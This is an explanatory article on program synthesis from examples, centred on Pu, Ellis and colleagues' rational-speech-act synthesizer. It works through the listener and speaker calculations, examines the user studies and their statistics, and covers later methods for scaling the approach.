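# Program Synthesis with Pragmatic Communication: Yewen Pu, Kevin Ellis and Colleagues on Reading Examples as Chosen on Purpose

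## From ambiguous examples to a synthesizer that asks why they were chosen

Program synthesis is the automatic construction of a program from a description of what it should do. In programming by example, the description is a set of input-output examples. For instance, a spreadsheet user types the result they want for one or two rows, and the system looks for a program that produces those results and runs it on the remaining rows. The best-known such system is FlashFill, which Microsoft includes in Excel. Gulwani described its string-processing language and synthesis algorithm in *Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets Using Input-Output Examples* (2011).

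More than one program usually fits a user's examples, so a synthesizer needs some way to choose among them. In *Program Synthesis with Pragmatic Communication* (2020), Yewen Pu, Kevin Ellis, Marta Kryven, Joshua Tenenbaum and Armando Solar-Lezama proposed treating the examples as deliberate choices. Their synthesizer scores a program on whether it fits the examples and on how likely a helpful user would have been to pick those examples to convey it. They presented the work at the machine learning conference NeurIPS and reported that people in their user study needed fewer examples with this synthesizer than with an ordinary one.

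### How many programs fit one example

Suppose a user has a column of full names and wants the title "Mr" in front of each surname. The user gives one example, "Richard Feynman" to "Mr Feynman". One synthesizer then turned "Stephen Wolfram" into "Ms Wolfram". A program that behaves this way writes a capital M, then the first letter of the forename in lower case, then the surname. Because the r in "Mr" is also Richard's initial, the program is consistent, meaning that it gives the right output on every example supplied so far.

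Coincidences like this are common because the space of programs is so large. In *Predicting a Correct Program in Programming by Example*, Singh and Gulwani (2015) counted the programs that FlashFill finds for a similar task, "Roger" to "Mr. Roger". The system has more than a thousand ways to extract the letter r from "Roger" and more than ten thousand ways to produce "Roger", which combine into over ten million programs from one example. Every program that copies the r in "Mr." from the input is wrong. Chan and Cotterell (2026) point out in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* that in a general-purpose language such as Python, any finite set of examples fits infinitely many programs that give different outputs on other inputs.

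More examples would help, but people do not reliably supply the ones an ordinary synthesizer needs. In *Can Humans Teach Machines to Code?*, Hocquette, Langer and colleagues (2026) asked 39 people to teach simple list operations to a computer with up to ten examples each. To teach "return the last element", one participant gave two four-element lists, and a synthesizer learned "return the fourth element". An expert who knew how the synthesizers worked needed only one six-element list, because "return the sixth element" is a more complex program than "return the last".

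### Priors, and what they leave out

The usual remedy is a prior, a preference among programs that the designer fixes before seeing any examples. The oldest prior favours short programs. It does badly on the "Mr" task because the correct program contains a constant, which short programs tend to avoid. Designers can instead learn the preference from past tasks. Singh and Gulwani did this for FlashFill, using about 175 tasks from the Excel team and help forums, and cut the average number of examples needed from 4.17 to 1.48. In *Learning to Learn Programs from Examples*, Ellis and Gulwani (2017) recall that Microsoft refused to ship FlashFill until it could learn common tasks from one example.

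Still, preferences that suit one task can hurt another. To produce "Mr. Roger", the system should treat a single letter of the output as a constant, but to turn "Mark Sipser" into "M.Sipser", it should copy the single letter M from the input. Singh and Gulwani handle this conflict by adding features, such as whether the letter keeps its case and how often people extract a first capital.

Failures like "Ms Wolfram" partly motivated Ellis and Gulwani's 2017 work. In their example, a user wants to add "Dr." before each professor's first name in a column. The user gives "Dr. Rebecca" as the output for "Rebecca", and PROSE, the Microsoft library that grew out of FlashFill, returns "Do. Oliver" in the next row. Its hand-written prior penalized constants and favored extracting the first character. Replacing it with a prior learned over the structure of programs produced the same error.

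Ellis and Gulwani therefore scored what a program does when it runs. The faulty program extracts the first letter of "Rebecca" and then the whole name, so it reads the same text twice, which intended programs seldom do. A penalty on overlapping extractions removes the error. They built three such features by hand for the execution of string programs and about a dozen more for how the outputs look, then learned the weights from data. On a collection of 447 string tasks, the combined model got 83.5% of the tasks held out from training right. PROSE, which engineers had tuned to the collection, got 76.4% right.

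The approach works, but somebody has to know which oddities to look for. For example, the overlap penalty would not apply to the "Ms Wolfram" program, because the R of "Richard" and the surname "Feynman" are separate pieces of text. Ellis and Gulwani also acknowledge that their particular features would not carry over to, say, programs that draw graphics.

A current version of the remedy takes its prior from a language model. Chan and Cotterell sample candidate programs from the model, weight them, and then question the user, each time choosing the input whose output would be most informative. On CodeARC, a benchmark of Python functions, this raised accuracy by up to 22 percentage points over a language model alone. They also prove that, leaving aside programs that behave alike on the test inputs, their procedure fails exactly when an incorrect program has higher prior probability than the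 correct one and fits every answer the user has given.

That condition follows from using examples only to rule out the programs that contradict them. The remaining programs keep the order the prior gave them, even when the user's example conveys one of them well and another poorly. Pu and colleagues set out to recover the information in the user's choice of example.

### Examples as moves in a cooperative game

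The idea comes from the philosophy of language. In *Logic and Conversation*, Grice (1975) argued that people in conversation normally cooperate and expect each other to, and that listeners rely on this to infer more than the words strictly state. In his example, someone asks how a mutual friend is getting on in a new job at a bank, and hears that the friend likes his colleagues "and he hasn't been to prison yet". The remark may well be true, but the listener wonders why anyone would make it, and infers something about the friend or his colleagues.

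One of the expectations Grice lists, quantity, is that people give as much information as the purpose requires and no more. He thought this applied to purposeful joint action in general. If you are helping me mend a car and I need four screws, I expect you to hand me four, not two or six. The argument doesn't depend on words, so an input-output pair typed into a spreadsheet can also be a cooperative contribution.

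Frank and Goodman (2012), in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*, quantified this with a reference game, a cooperative game in which a speaker picks signals so that a listener can identify the intended item. For example, the objects might be a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, and the speaker, limited to one word, might say "blue". Taken literally, the word is equally likely to mean either blue object. But a speaker who meant the circle could have said "circle", which fits only one object. Frank and Goodman weight each true word by one over the number of objects it fits. A speaker who means the blue circle therefore gives "circle" weight 1 and "blue" weight 1/2, and says "blue" a third of the time. For the blue square, "blue" and "square" each fit two objects, so the speaker says "blue" half the time. If the two blue objects are otherwise equally likely topics,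 a listener who hears "blue" should assign probability 3/5 to the blue square and 2/5 to the blue circle.

Frank and Goodman had one group of people bet on which word a speaker would use and another bet on which object a speaker meant. The model's predictions correlated with the first set of bets at 0.98 and with the second at 0.99 (0.87 without the cases where the model predicted 0 or 100). This is good evidence that people draw such inferences about three coloured shapes, but it does not show that they choose examples for a synthesizer in the same way.

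Linguists call this family of models rational speech acts, or RSA. Pu and colleagues apply it to program synthesis by treating the user as the speaker and the synthesizer as the listener. The intended program replaces the object, and each input-output example replaces a word. The game succeeds if the synthesizer returns the program the user had in mind.

### The literal listener, the pragmatic speaker and the pragmatic listener

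The model consists of three probability distributions, each built from the one before. Let h be a program and D the examples u₁, …, uₙ in the order the user gives them. Let c(h, D) be 1 if h is consistent with every example in D, and 0 otherwise.

The literal listener, L0, is a synthesizer that treats all consistent programs as equally likely:

L0(h | D) = c(h, D) / Σₕ′ c(h′, D)

The sum in the denominator counts the consistent programs. If four programs fit, each gets 1/4.

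The pragmatic speaker, S1, is a modelled user who favours examples that make the literal listener more likely to find the program. Given h and the examples so far, the probability of the next example is

S1(uᵢ | h, u₁…uᵢ₋₁) = L0(h | u₁…uᵢ) / Σᵤ L0(h | u₁…uᵢ₋₁, u)

where u in the denominator runs over the examples that the user could give next. An example that leaves few rivals to h gets a high probability, and an example that is false of h gets none. The probability of the whole sequence is the product of the steps:

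S1(D | h) = S1(u₁ | h) × S1(u₂ | h, u₁) × … × S1(uₙ | h, u₁…uₙ₋₁)

This speaker is incremental, picking one example at a time without planning the whole set. The construction comes from *An Incremental Iterated Response Model of Pragmatics* (Cohn-Gordon, Goodman and Potts, 2018), which applies RSA to sentences word by word and multiplies the probabilities of the steps using the chain rule. The paper shows that the word-by-word speaker and the whole-sentence speaker can differ even in which sentence they rank best. In one respect, the method is simpler for examples than for sentences, because part of a list of examples is itself a list of examples, and L0 can be applied to it directly. Part of a sentence has no truth value, so Cohn-Gordon and colleagues had to define a graded meaning for it from its possible completions.

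The pragmatic listener, L1, is a synthesizer that assumes its examples come from the pragmatic speaker. It inverts S1 by Bayes' rule:

L1(h | D) = S1(D | h) / Σₕ′ S1(D | h′)

The formula gives every program the same prior probability, so any preference among the consistent programs comes from the speaker model alone. Frank and Goodman's listener model included a term for how likely each object was to come up, and one could multiply S1(D | h) by a prior over programs in the same way.

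### A game on four cells

Pu and colleagues illustrate the calculation with a game small enough to work through by hand. A program is an unbroken line segment that occupies one or more cells in a row of four, so there are ten programs: four of length one, three of length two, two of length three, and one that fills the row. An example is a single cell labeled as occupied or empty, so there are eight possible examples.

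Here the cells are numbered 1 to 4 from the left. The user marks cell 2 as occupied (the example u2) and then cell 3 (u4). Four segments fit both examples: cells 2–3 (which the paper labels h5), cells 1–3 (h2), cells 2–4 (h6) and the full row (h3). L0 gives each of them a probability of 1/4, but most people would guess the two-cell segment.

The calculation of S1 for h5 starts with the first example. Four examples are true of this segment: cell 1 is empty, cell 2 is occupied, cell 3 is occupied, and cell 4 is empty. Each alone fits six of the ten segments, so L0 would give h5 a probability of 1/6 after any of them. The modelled user therefore picks each of the four, including u2, with probability 0.25.

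Six segments now remain. If the user next marks cell 1 as empty, three will be left, and L0 will give h5 a probability of 1/3. Marking cell 3 as occupied or cell 4 as empty would leave four, so L0 would give h5 1/4 in either case. The probability of u4 is therefore 1/4 divided by (1/3 + 1/4 + 1/4), which is 0.3. Multiplying the probabilities of the two steps gives 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075.

The same procedure gives a lower result for the full row. A user who means the full row would do better to start by marking an end cell, since each end cell is in only four segments, so the probability of u2 is 0.2. After u2, marking cell 4 as occupied would leave just two candidates, and this strong alternative lowers the probability of u4 to 3/13, about 0.231.

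| Segment | L0 | S1, first example | S1, second example | Product | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h5 (cells 2–3) | 0.25 | 0.250 | 0.300 | 0.075 | 0.31 |
| h2 (cells 1–3) | 0.25 | 0.222 | 0.300 | 0.067 | 0.28 |
| h6 (cells 2–4) | 0.25 | 0.222 | 0.231 | 0.051 | 0.21 |
| h3 (cells 1–4) | 0.25 | 0.200 | 0.231 | 0.046 | 0.19 |

The last column divides each product by the sum of the four, about 0.239. L1 picks the two-cell segment, as a person would, but by a small margin. It assigns a probability of more than two thirds to the user having meant some other segment.

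h5 wins because a user with one of the longer segments in mind would have had even better examples to give, and the user did not give them. The two examples are not the best available for h5 either, since after u2 the modelled user is more likely to mark cell 1 as empty (probability 0.4) than cell 3 as occupied (0.3).

The probability of 0.3 for u4 depends on leaving the example already used out of the normalising sum. If the user could mark cell 2 as occupied a second time, that would add another 1/6 to the denominator and lower the probability to 0.25. The final scores would become 0.31, 0.27, 0.22 and 0.20, but the order of the segments would stay the same.

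### The order of the examples matters

In the table, h2 scores higher than h6, although the two segments are mirror images and the examples mark the two middle cells. The scores differ because of the order in which the user marked those cells.

Reflecting the row left to right swaps cells 2 and 3 and swaps h2 and h6, but leaves h5, h3 and the rules of the game unchanged. So if the user marks cell 3 first and cell 2 second, every number in the table still holds with h2 and h6 exchanged, and h6 gets 0.28 while h2 gets 0.21. Marking the same two cells in the opposite order therefore reverses the preference between h2 and h6. A prior cannot do this, because its ranking of the two programs is fixed before the user gives any examples.

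The reason is that, after marking cell 2, a user thinking of cells 2–4 could mark cell 4 and cut the candidates to two, while a user thinking of cells 1–3 could at best cut them to three, by marking cell 1. Choosing cell 3 is therefore stronger evidence against cells 2–4 than against cells 1–3.

A speaker who chose both examples together, as a pair, would not produce the order effect, because L0 depends only on which examples are in the set. With this speaker, the calculation gives 0.30 for h5, 0.26 each for h2 and h6, and 0.18 for h3. The order effect therefore comes from the incremental speaker, not from pragmatic reasoning itself. Whether it is desirable depends on whether real users choose their examples one at a time, based on what is still unclear.

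### A preference without user data

Pu and colleagues describe their preference among programs as "derived by modeling the program synthesis task as rational communication", unlike preferences that engineers write by hand or fit to a collection of past tasks. Computing L1 requires the list of programs, the list of possible examples and the table of which examples are true of which programs, all of which a synthesizer already needs to check consistency. The calculation uses no recordings of users and has no weights to train.

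A small change to the game shows how the preference arises. Suppose users can only mark cells as occupied and cannot report empty ones. The ten segments are the same, and the same four still fit after u2 and u4, so L0 still gives each 1/4. But a user with cells 2–3 in mind now has only two true things to say, and has said both. L1's probability for h5 rises from 0.31 to 0.65, while h2 gets 0.16, h6 gets 0.12 and the full row gets 0.06. The preference changes because the user has fewer alternatives to choose from, even though the synthesizer has no built-in assumption that short segments are more natural or more common.

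The method still relies on a specific assumption about people, S1, in which the user knows which programs are possible, sees which of them each example would rule out, and chooses examples accordingly. Hocquette and colleagues' participant with the two four-element lists plainly did not choose this way. The derivation uses a theory of how users choose examples where other systems use a record of what past users wanted, so a synthesizer can favor some programs over others in a new domain before anyone has used it there.

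## The user studies: grid patterns and regular expressions

Pu and colleagues tested their synthesizer with human users on a drawing task. The user has to convey a pattern on a 7-by-7 grid where every cell holds a chicken, a pig or a pebble. The animals can be red, green or blue, and the pebbles have no colour. A program places a rectangle on the grid, gives it a border one to three cells thick, and fills the border with one kind of animal and the inside with animals or pebbles. The animals either share one colour or alternate between two, by column, by row or like a chessboard. Pebbles fill the rest of the grid.

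An example consists of one cell and the symbol in it. With 49 cells and seven symbols, there are 343 possible examples, and 49 of them are true of any given pattern. Many programs draw the same pattern, and Pu and colleagues had 17,976 distinct patterns after removing duplicates. Reviewer 1, one of the paper's anonymous NeurIPS reviewers, pointed out that this step takes the structure of the programs out of the problem. The remaining problem is a reference game with a very large number of objects, which happen to be pictures.

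The analysis covers 48 people, who each tried to convey ten patterns to two robots, in random order, by placing symbols one at a time. One robot, L0, picked at random among the patterns that fitted the symbols so far. The other, L1, picked the pattern with the highest score under its model of a helpful user.

Participants needed 2.8 fewer symbols per pattern with L1 (95% confidence interval 2.35 to 3.22). Afterwards, 37 of the 48 (77%) said that L1 was the easier robot to work with. They explained that they could mark the corners of a pattern with L1, but resorted to surrounding it with pebbles with L0. This makes sense because the symbols at the corners of a box often fit larger boxes too, and L0 has no basis for choosing the smaller one until a pebble rules the others out. L1 can infer that a user with a larger box in mind would probably have marked cells further out.

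### Checking the statistics

Pu and colleagues also used a regression to test whether people improved with practice. The number of symbols people used fell by 0.14 per trial with L1 and by 0.04 with L0, but the difference between the slopes just missed the usual threshold for significance (p < .06). Reviewer 1 thought this was weak support for the claim that users quickly learn to communicate with a pragmatic synthesizer. Taken at face value, the slopes imply that L1's advantage grew by only 0.1 symbols per trial, from about 2.3 symbols on the first trial to about 3.2 on the tenth, so most of it was there from the start.

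The regression also looks more precise than it is. Pu and colleagues fitted it to 20 averages, one for each robot on each trial, and averaging over the participants removes most of the variation between them. The R-squared (the share of variation that a model accounts for) describes how well a line fits these averages, and would be much lower for the individual games.

The test of people's preference between the robots contains an error, but it doesn't change the conclusion. Of the 48 participants, 37 chose one robot and 11 chose the other. If nobody had a real preference, 24 would be expected to choose each, which gives a chi-square of about 14.1. The paper reports 26.042, which is the value from a continuity-corrected test that counts everybody twice, treating the 37 and the 11 as yes answers from two separate groups of 48. The correct value is still highly significant (p is about .0002).

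The paper reports another comparison as significant with p = .3, which is too high to be significant. This is probably a misprint for .03, since the difference for that comparison is d = 2.8, and a somewhat larger one, d = 3.5, has p = .004.

None of this threatens the main result. The 2.8-symbol saving is large, its confidence interval is far from zero, and it agrees with what people said about the two robots. The saving was measured on only ten patterns, so it could be larger or smaller on others. It is harder to decide what a win over L0 means.

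### A hand-made prior and a simulated user

L0 is a weak baseline because it has no preference among consistent programs. As the history of FlashFill shows, synthesizers that people actually use do have one. Two of the four reviewers complained about this. Reviewer 1 asked for a comparison with a synthesizer that had a prior over reasonable programs, and Reviewer 3 wanted the evaluation to include other approaches to ambiguity.

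Pu and colleagues responded with a simulation. They wrote a prior by hand that prefers patterns with fewer symbols and fewer kinds of symbol, and had a synthesizer use it to rank the consistent patterns. The modelled user S1 supplied the examples. The synthesizer with the prior and L1 came within half a symbol of each other, with averages of 3.34 and 3.8 symbols per pattern. (The formula that the paper prints for the prior contradicts the description in words, so it would be hard to rebuild this baseline from the paper alone.)

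This result arguably favours L1, because L1 needed no hand-written preference to achieve it, which would be very useful in a domain where nobody knows what a sensible prior looks like. But it also means that a few minutes of thought about what patterns people tend to draw might give most of the same benefit with far less computation. The simulation can't show which synthesizer is better for people, because its simulated user, S1, is the user that L1 assumes, which puts the prior at a disadvantage. No participant used the synthesizer with the prior, so the user study can't separate the value of pragmatic reasoning from the value of having any sensible preference.

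In a second simulation, S1 surprisingly did about as well with L0 as with L1 (p = .6). If the whole benefit of L1 came from users choosing their examples well, S1 should have benefited too, because it is designed to choose well. S1's examples probably leave L0 so few candidate patterns that ranking them makes little difference. People are less thorough. They mark a couple of corners and expect the robot to infer the pattern, which leaves more candidates and makes the ranking useful. L1 therefore helped more with people than with S1, even though L1 assumes its users choose examples as S1 does.

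The scoring may also have contributed. Reviewer 1 noted that the efficiency experiments sampled each guess from the listener's probabilities, where one would expect the listener to give its best guess. Sampling handicaps L1. In the four-cell game, L1 gave the two-cell segment a probability of 0.31, and L0 gave it 0.25. With sampling, L1 is right only slightly more often than L0, even though its best guess is always the two-cell segment.

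### Do people expect a pragmatic listener?

Pu and colleagues concluded from their study that people intuitively assume a listener is pragmatic, and find communication difficult when it isn't. Reviewer 1 offered a more mundane explanation, that L0 is worse at guessing. On this view, people give both robots much the same examples, and L1 makes better use of them. The reviewer proposed testing this by giving L0 the examples that people gave to L1. If L0 does about as well with them as it did with its own users' examples, then the users were not doing anything different.

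Four years later, Pu, Vaduguru and colleagues (2024) published the numbers needed for this test in *Amortizing Pragmatic Program Synthesis with Rankings*. They were testing a faster substitute for L1 in a replay study, which feeds examples recorded from earlier users to a different synthesizer, and they included L0 and L1 for comparison. The table gives the share of recordings in which each synthesizer found the intended grid pattern at some point.

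| Source of the examples | L0 | L1 |
|---|---|---|
| People working with L0 (254 recordings) | 63.78% | 74.80% |
| People working with L1 (291 recordings) | 15.46% | 91.75% |

The top row supports the reviewer. Both synthesizers received the same examples, which people had chosen while working with L0, and L1 still found more of the patterns, so L0 is worse at guessing. But the left-hand column contradicts the reviewer's prediction. L0 found 64% of the patterns from its own users' examples and only 15% from the examples people had given to L1.

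*Amortizing Pragmatic Program Synthesis with Rankings* (Pu, Vaduguru and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, offers an explanation. The examples people gave to L0 leave so few consistent programs that almost any ranking of them will work, while the examples people gave to L1 leave many and depend on L1's particular ranking to pick out the right one. This matches the participants' own accounts of using fences for L0 and corners for L1.

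The recordings stop when the robot gets the answer. Someone working with L1 might place three symbols, see the right pattern and move on. In the replay, L0 receives only those three symbols, whereas a person working with L0 would have seen a wrong guess and placed a fourth. People used 2.8 fewer symbols with L1, so L0 fails on many recordings just because they are short. The 15% figure therefore reflects both the kind of examples people gave and how many they gave.

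The same rule distorts the top row. Recordings made with L0 tend to run longer than L1 would have needed, and the final success rate doesn't measure how early L1 finds the pattern. L0 guesses at random among the consistent patterns, so a game it won with a lucky guess can fail on replay. Pu and colleagues warn that a replayed user cannot adapt to the synthesizer. The replay also has little more than half of the 480 games per robot that 48 people with ten patterns each should have produced.

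A fairer version of the reviewer's test would compare L0's success after the same number of symbols from each set of recordings, say the first three. A test of the claim about what people assume should use the first symbol each participant placed, before any robot had responded. People who built fences after seeing L0 fail were adapting to feedback. They may have expected a pragmatic listener at the outset, or they may have expected nothing in particular and started with whatever took the least effort.

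### Regular expressions

The second user study used regular expressions, which are familiar to programmers. A regular expression is a short formula for a set of strings, and people use them for jobs like finding all the phone numbers in a document. In *The Usability of Pragmatic Communication in Regular Expression Synthesis*, Vaithilingam, Pu and Glassman (2023) built a pragmatic synthesizer for a small family of these expressions. Each expression is a chain of parts, and each part is a 0, a 1 or [01] (either digit), followed by a mark for how often it occurs: {1} for once, {2} for twice, + for once or more and * for any number of times, including none. For example, 1*0{1} describes any number of 1s followed by a single 0. The researchers generated 10,000 such expressions and kept 350 at random so that the calculation would be fast enough for live use. The possible examples were all strings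 of 0s and 1s up to ten digits long.

Thirty people took part, 26 of them Master's or PhD students, and more than half had less than a year's experience with regexes. Each participant had to convey four expressions, trying each one with both a pragmatic and a non-pragmatic robot before moving on to the next. The robot that went first alternated from task to task, and participants did not know which was which. Each robot showed a new guess after every change to the examples. Half of the participants could give only positive examples (strings that the expression matches), while the other half could also give negative examples (strings that it doesn't match).

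| Attempts that succeeded | L1 | L0 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive examples only | 57 of 60 | 29 of 60 |
| Positive and negative examples | 59 of 60 | 58 of 60 |

The abstract gives L0's success rate with positive examples as 51%, but the counts here are 29 out of 60, or 48%. The 51% looks like the failure rate, since 31 out of 60 is just under 52%.

L0 did poorly in the first row largely because of the task. A positive example can rule out an expression that is too narrow but never one that is too broad, because the broader expression matches every string the target matches. The expression [01]*, for example, matches everything, so no number of positive examples can rule it out. However many the user gives, L0 still chooses at random between the target and all the broader expressions. In 14 of the 60 attempts, people typed in every positive example they could and the robot still didn't find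 the target.

L1 can avoid this problem, as Vaithilingam and colleagues illustrate with a game of four expressions and four strings. The user gives 0000 and 0010. Two expressions fit these examples: [01]* and [01]+0+, whose strings must end in 0. L0 gives each a probability of 1/2. But a user who meant [01]* could also have given 0111, the only string in the game that ends in 1, so they would have been less likely to choose 0000 and 0010 than a user who meant [01]+0+. L1 therefore gives [01]+0+ a probability of 0.66 and [01]* a probability of 0.34.

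Many synthesizers return the shortest consistent program, but the baseline in this study chose at random. Vaithilingam and colleagues explain that the shortest program in this language is [01]*, so a synthesizer that preferred short expressions would have given that answer to every set of positive examples and been useless. That is a fair reason to reject a preference for short expressions, but the study still has the weakness that reviewers had found in the first one. A fixed preference for expressions that match fewer strings would also have ranked [01]* last, and nobody tested it with the participants.

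When people could give negative examples, they succeeded about as often with L0 as with L1, but they still gave more examples with L0. Across both conditions, people gave a median of 2 examples per task with L1 and 5 with L0, and the means were 3.14 and 5.46. The difference in the number of examples was significant whether or not negatives were available. Based on those means, people gave 42% fewer examples with L1. The abstract reports 57% and the introduction 44%, and neither follows exactly from the published averages. The standard deviation printed for L1, 0.22, can't be right, because if half of the counts are 2 or lower and the mean is above 3, it has to be several times larger. It may be a standard error.

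The order in which people gave their examples is some evidence of what they expect from a listener. In the group that could give both positive and negative examples, people opened with a positive one in 87% of tasks. The first three examples were all positive in 80% of tasks with L1 but in only 48% with L0. Ten of the 15 people in this group said that they had to give L0 more negative examples to steer it away from wrong guesses. So people seem to have begun in much the same way with both robots, then switched to negative examples when L0 kept guessing wrong. Starting with clear positive examples makes sense with a listener who draws sensible conclusions from them, but it is also easier, as several participants remarked, than thinking up strings that would expose a particular mistake.

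Some participants' behaviour when L0 failed is perhaps better evidence. Six wanted to re-enter an example they had already given, which is pointless with L0 because a repeated string rules out nothing new. One wanted to emphasise the example, another expected the robot to learn more from it now that it had seen the rest, and three admitted that their reason was partly spite. Five people working with L0 blamed themselves, and one asked aloud, "Am I doing something wrong?" All five successfully communicated the same expression to L1. On the other hand, four participants typed as many positive examples as they could think of without looking at the robot's guesses, which is not how the modelled user S1 behaves.

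In the final survey 26 of the 30 preferred L1. They also rated it as less frustrating and less mentally demanding.

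## Computing the inference for larger sets of programs

The user studies involved 17,976 grid patterns and 350 regular expressions. These sets are small for program synthesis, where over ten million programs can fit a single spreadsheet example. The pragmatic listener is hard to apply to larger sets because of the amount of counting it requires.

### What the calculation costs

L1 compares programs by how likely the user would have been to give these examples for each one. For each program, S1 scores every example the user could have given at each step, and each score requires L0 to count the programs that would still fit. With |H| programs, |U| possible examples and |D| examples given, Pu and colleagues state the complexity of the direct calculation as O(|H|²|U||D|²), so the number of operations grows in proportion to that product. On the grid, this is roughly 110 billion operations for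 a single example.

Their algorithm avoids much of this by preparing two lookup tables. M_L stores, for each example, the set of programs that fit it, and M_S stores, for each program, the set of examples that are true of it. To find the programs that fit several examples, the synthesizer intersects their sets in M_L. The earlier examples stay the same while S1 compares candidates for the next one, so the synthesizer saves the intersection for the earlier examples and intersects it with each candidate's set. It also skips every program that contradicts the examples and every example that is false of the program. This reduces the complexity to O(|M_L|²|M_S||D|²), where |M_L| and |M_S| are the sizes of the largest set in each table.

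Only 49 of the 343 grid examples are true of any given pattern, so S1's sum has a seventh as many terms. The reduction in programs depends on the example. An average example fits a seventh of the patterns, about 2,570, and the total work then falls by a factor of 343. But a pebble in a corner cell fits most of the patterns, because few rectangles reach the corner. The worst case therefore takes much closer to the original amount of work, and the algorithm is fastest when users give informative examples.

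The tables still have to list every program and every example. Reviewer 2 at NeurIPS called this the paper's most significant weakness and doubted that caching alone would bring the method to the program spaces that other synthesizers handle. Reviewer 4 agreed that the method would not scale, but thought it could suit block-based programming tools for beginners. The area chair recommended accepting the paper but also listed enumeration among its significant weaknesses.

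Reviewer 1 made a related complaint, that merging programs with identical output discards their structure. If two grid programs put the left edge of the box in the same column, a synthesizer that treats programs as items on a list can't use that similarity and has to visit both. In their reply to the reviewers, Pu and colleagues made two proposals for larger domains: doing the compute-intensive reasoning in advance, and replacing the literal models with learned ones. Reviewer 1 expected the first to be tricky.

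### One grammar choice at a time

Vaduguru, Ellis and Pu (2022), in *Efficient Pragmatic Program Synthesis with Informative Specifications*, brought the structure back. A grid program is a series of choices from a grammar (the rules for writing programs in the language), such as the left edge, the thickness of the border and the colour. Their synthesizer infers each choice separately and multiplies the results:

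Q(h | D) = Q¹(R₁ | D) × Q²(R₂ | D) × … × Qᴷ(R_K | D)

Here R₁ to R_K are the choices that make up program h. The factored literal listener bases each Q on how often a choice occurs among the programs that fit the examples. The factored pragmatic listener then runs the speaker-and-listener calculation on each choice separately, which takes little computation because each choice has few possible values. A left edge, for instance, has only seven. The synthesizer ranks whole programs by the product of their choices' probabilities and tries them from most to least probable until it finds one that fits the examples or has tried 50.

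Multiplying the probabilities treats the choices as independent, which they usually aren't. In the game of line segments on four cells, a program is a choice of left end and right end. If the user marks cell 1 as empty, six segments fit, and their left and right ends can each be at cell 2, 3 or 4. Multiplying the separate probabilities gives impossible combinations, such as a segment that starts at cell 4 and ends at cell 2, a total probability of 5/36. If the user instead marks cells 2 and 3 as occupied, the left end is at 1 or 2, the right end is at 3 or 4, and all four combinations are valid segments, so the approximation is exact.

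The experiments followed the same pattern. With examples that S1 chose for 1,000 random grid programs, the factored literal listener did about as well as the exact one. Randomly chosen examples gave poor results. On examples from the 2020 study, the factored literal listener did better than the exact L0, even though people had chosen those examples while working with the exact L0. Vaduguru and colleagues suggest that people may also think in factors, choosing an example to convey, say, one edge of the pattern.

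That may be right, but a simpler possibility is that almost any sensible preference among consistent programs beats choosing at random. Exact L0 gives them all equal probability, while multiplying makes some more probable than others. After the user marks cell 1 as empty, L0 gives each of the six remaining segments 1/6, while the factored listener gives the segment covering cells 2–4 a probability of 1/4 and every other segment less.

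The factored pragmatic listener matched exact L1 on S1's examples but did worse on the examples people had given L1. Vaduguru and colleagues attributed this to people having adapted to exact L1 as they worked with it. A more serious limitation is that both factored listeners still computed their probabilities by enumerating all the programs. The version that avoided this estimated the probabilities with a neural network, and its pragmatic listener did worse than the other two.

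### Replacing L1 with a fixed order

In their 2024 paper on rankings, Pu and colleagues do the slow calculation before the user arrives. For every program, S1 picks the most informative examples one at a time, and after each one L1 ranks the programs that still fit. This produces many rankings, each for a different list of examples. The system then condenses them into a global ranking, one fixed order of all programs. When a user gives examples, an ordinary synthesizer finds programs that fit, and the system returns the highest-ranked one.

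They tried two ways of condensing the rankings. The annealing method starts with a random global order, repeatedly draws two programs from one of L1's rankings, and swaps them in the global order if that ranking puts them in the opposite order. It stops once the rate of swaps stabilizes. The neural method trains small networks to score programs so that the program L1 ranks higher in a pair gets the higher score.

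Eight people tested the annealed ranking on a set of 3,500 regular expressions, ten times as many as in the earlier study and too many for L1 to run at conversational speed. Each person tried to convey four expressions to both the ranking synthesizer and L0. The ranking succeeded 93.75% of the time and L0 65.63%. These percentages correspond to 30 and 21 successes out of 32, although the caption to the results gives 24 expressions per condition. The difference is large for such a small study, but the comparison was again with L0, which does not favor some programs over others.

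Replays of the recordings from the earlier user studies allow a comparison with L1 itself.

| Source of the examples | L0 | Annealed ranking | Neural ranking | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, people working with L0 | 63.78% | 71.65% | 78.34% | 74.80% |
| Grid, people working with L1 | 15.46% | 49.82% | 86.94% | 91.75% |
| Regular expressions, people working with L0 | 28.33% | 81.67% | 35.00% | 88.33% |
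| Regular expressions, people working with L1 | 13.33% | 68.33% | 28.33% | 81.67% |

In each domain, a different ranking comes fairly close to L1. Pu and colleagues attribute the difference to the amount of training data, since the neural network had rankings from 17,976 programs on the grid and from only 350 expressions in the other domain. So a good fixed order exists for both domains, but someone building a synthesizer for a new domain would have to find out which method produces it.

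The rankings ran more than 100 times faster than L1 and took about as long as L0, because nearly all the remaining time went into finding consistent programs. But producing the rankings for the collection still requires L1's slow calculation, which Pu and colleagues expect to become the bottleneck in larger domains.

### With one example, the fixed order is exact

If the user gives only one example, nothing is lost at all. Pu and colleagues prove that L1 then ranks the consistent programs exactly as some fixed order would. The proof is short. Let n(u) be the number of programs that fit example u, so that L0 gives each of them 1/n(u). Let Z(h) be the sum of 1/n(u) over all the examples that are true of h. For any program h that fits u, the definition of the pragmatic speaker gives

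S1(u | h) = 1 / (n(u) × Z(h))

Now take two programs, h and h′, that both fit u. They have the same n(u), and L1 divides both of their S1 values by the same total, so

L1(h | u) / L1(h′ | u) = Z(h′) / Z(h)

The right-hand side doesn't contain u, so L1 ranks the program with the smaller Z higher whichever example the user gives. Sorting all the programs by Z gives the fixed order.

The result also holds if the speaker and listener reason about each other more deeply. Each further step multiplies every entry in L1's table by one number for its example and one for its program. The example's number cancels when L1 compares two programs, so their order depends only on the programs. A prior over programs would only change the programs' numbers.

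In the four-cell game, each example fits either four or six segments. Four examples are true of any given segment, so each of them adds 1/4 or 1/6 to that segment's Z.

| Segments | Z |
|---|---|
| Cells 2–3 (h5) | 2/3 |
| Cell 2, cell 3, cells 1–3 (h2), cells 2–4 (h6) | 3/4 |
| Cells 1–2, cells 3–4, full row (h3) | 5/6 |
| Cell 1, cell 4 | 11/12 |

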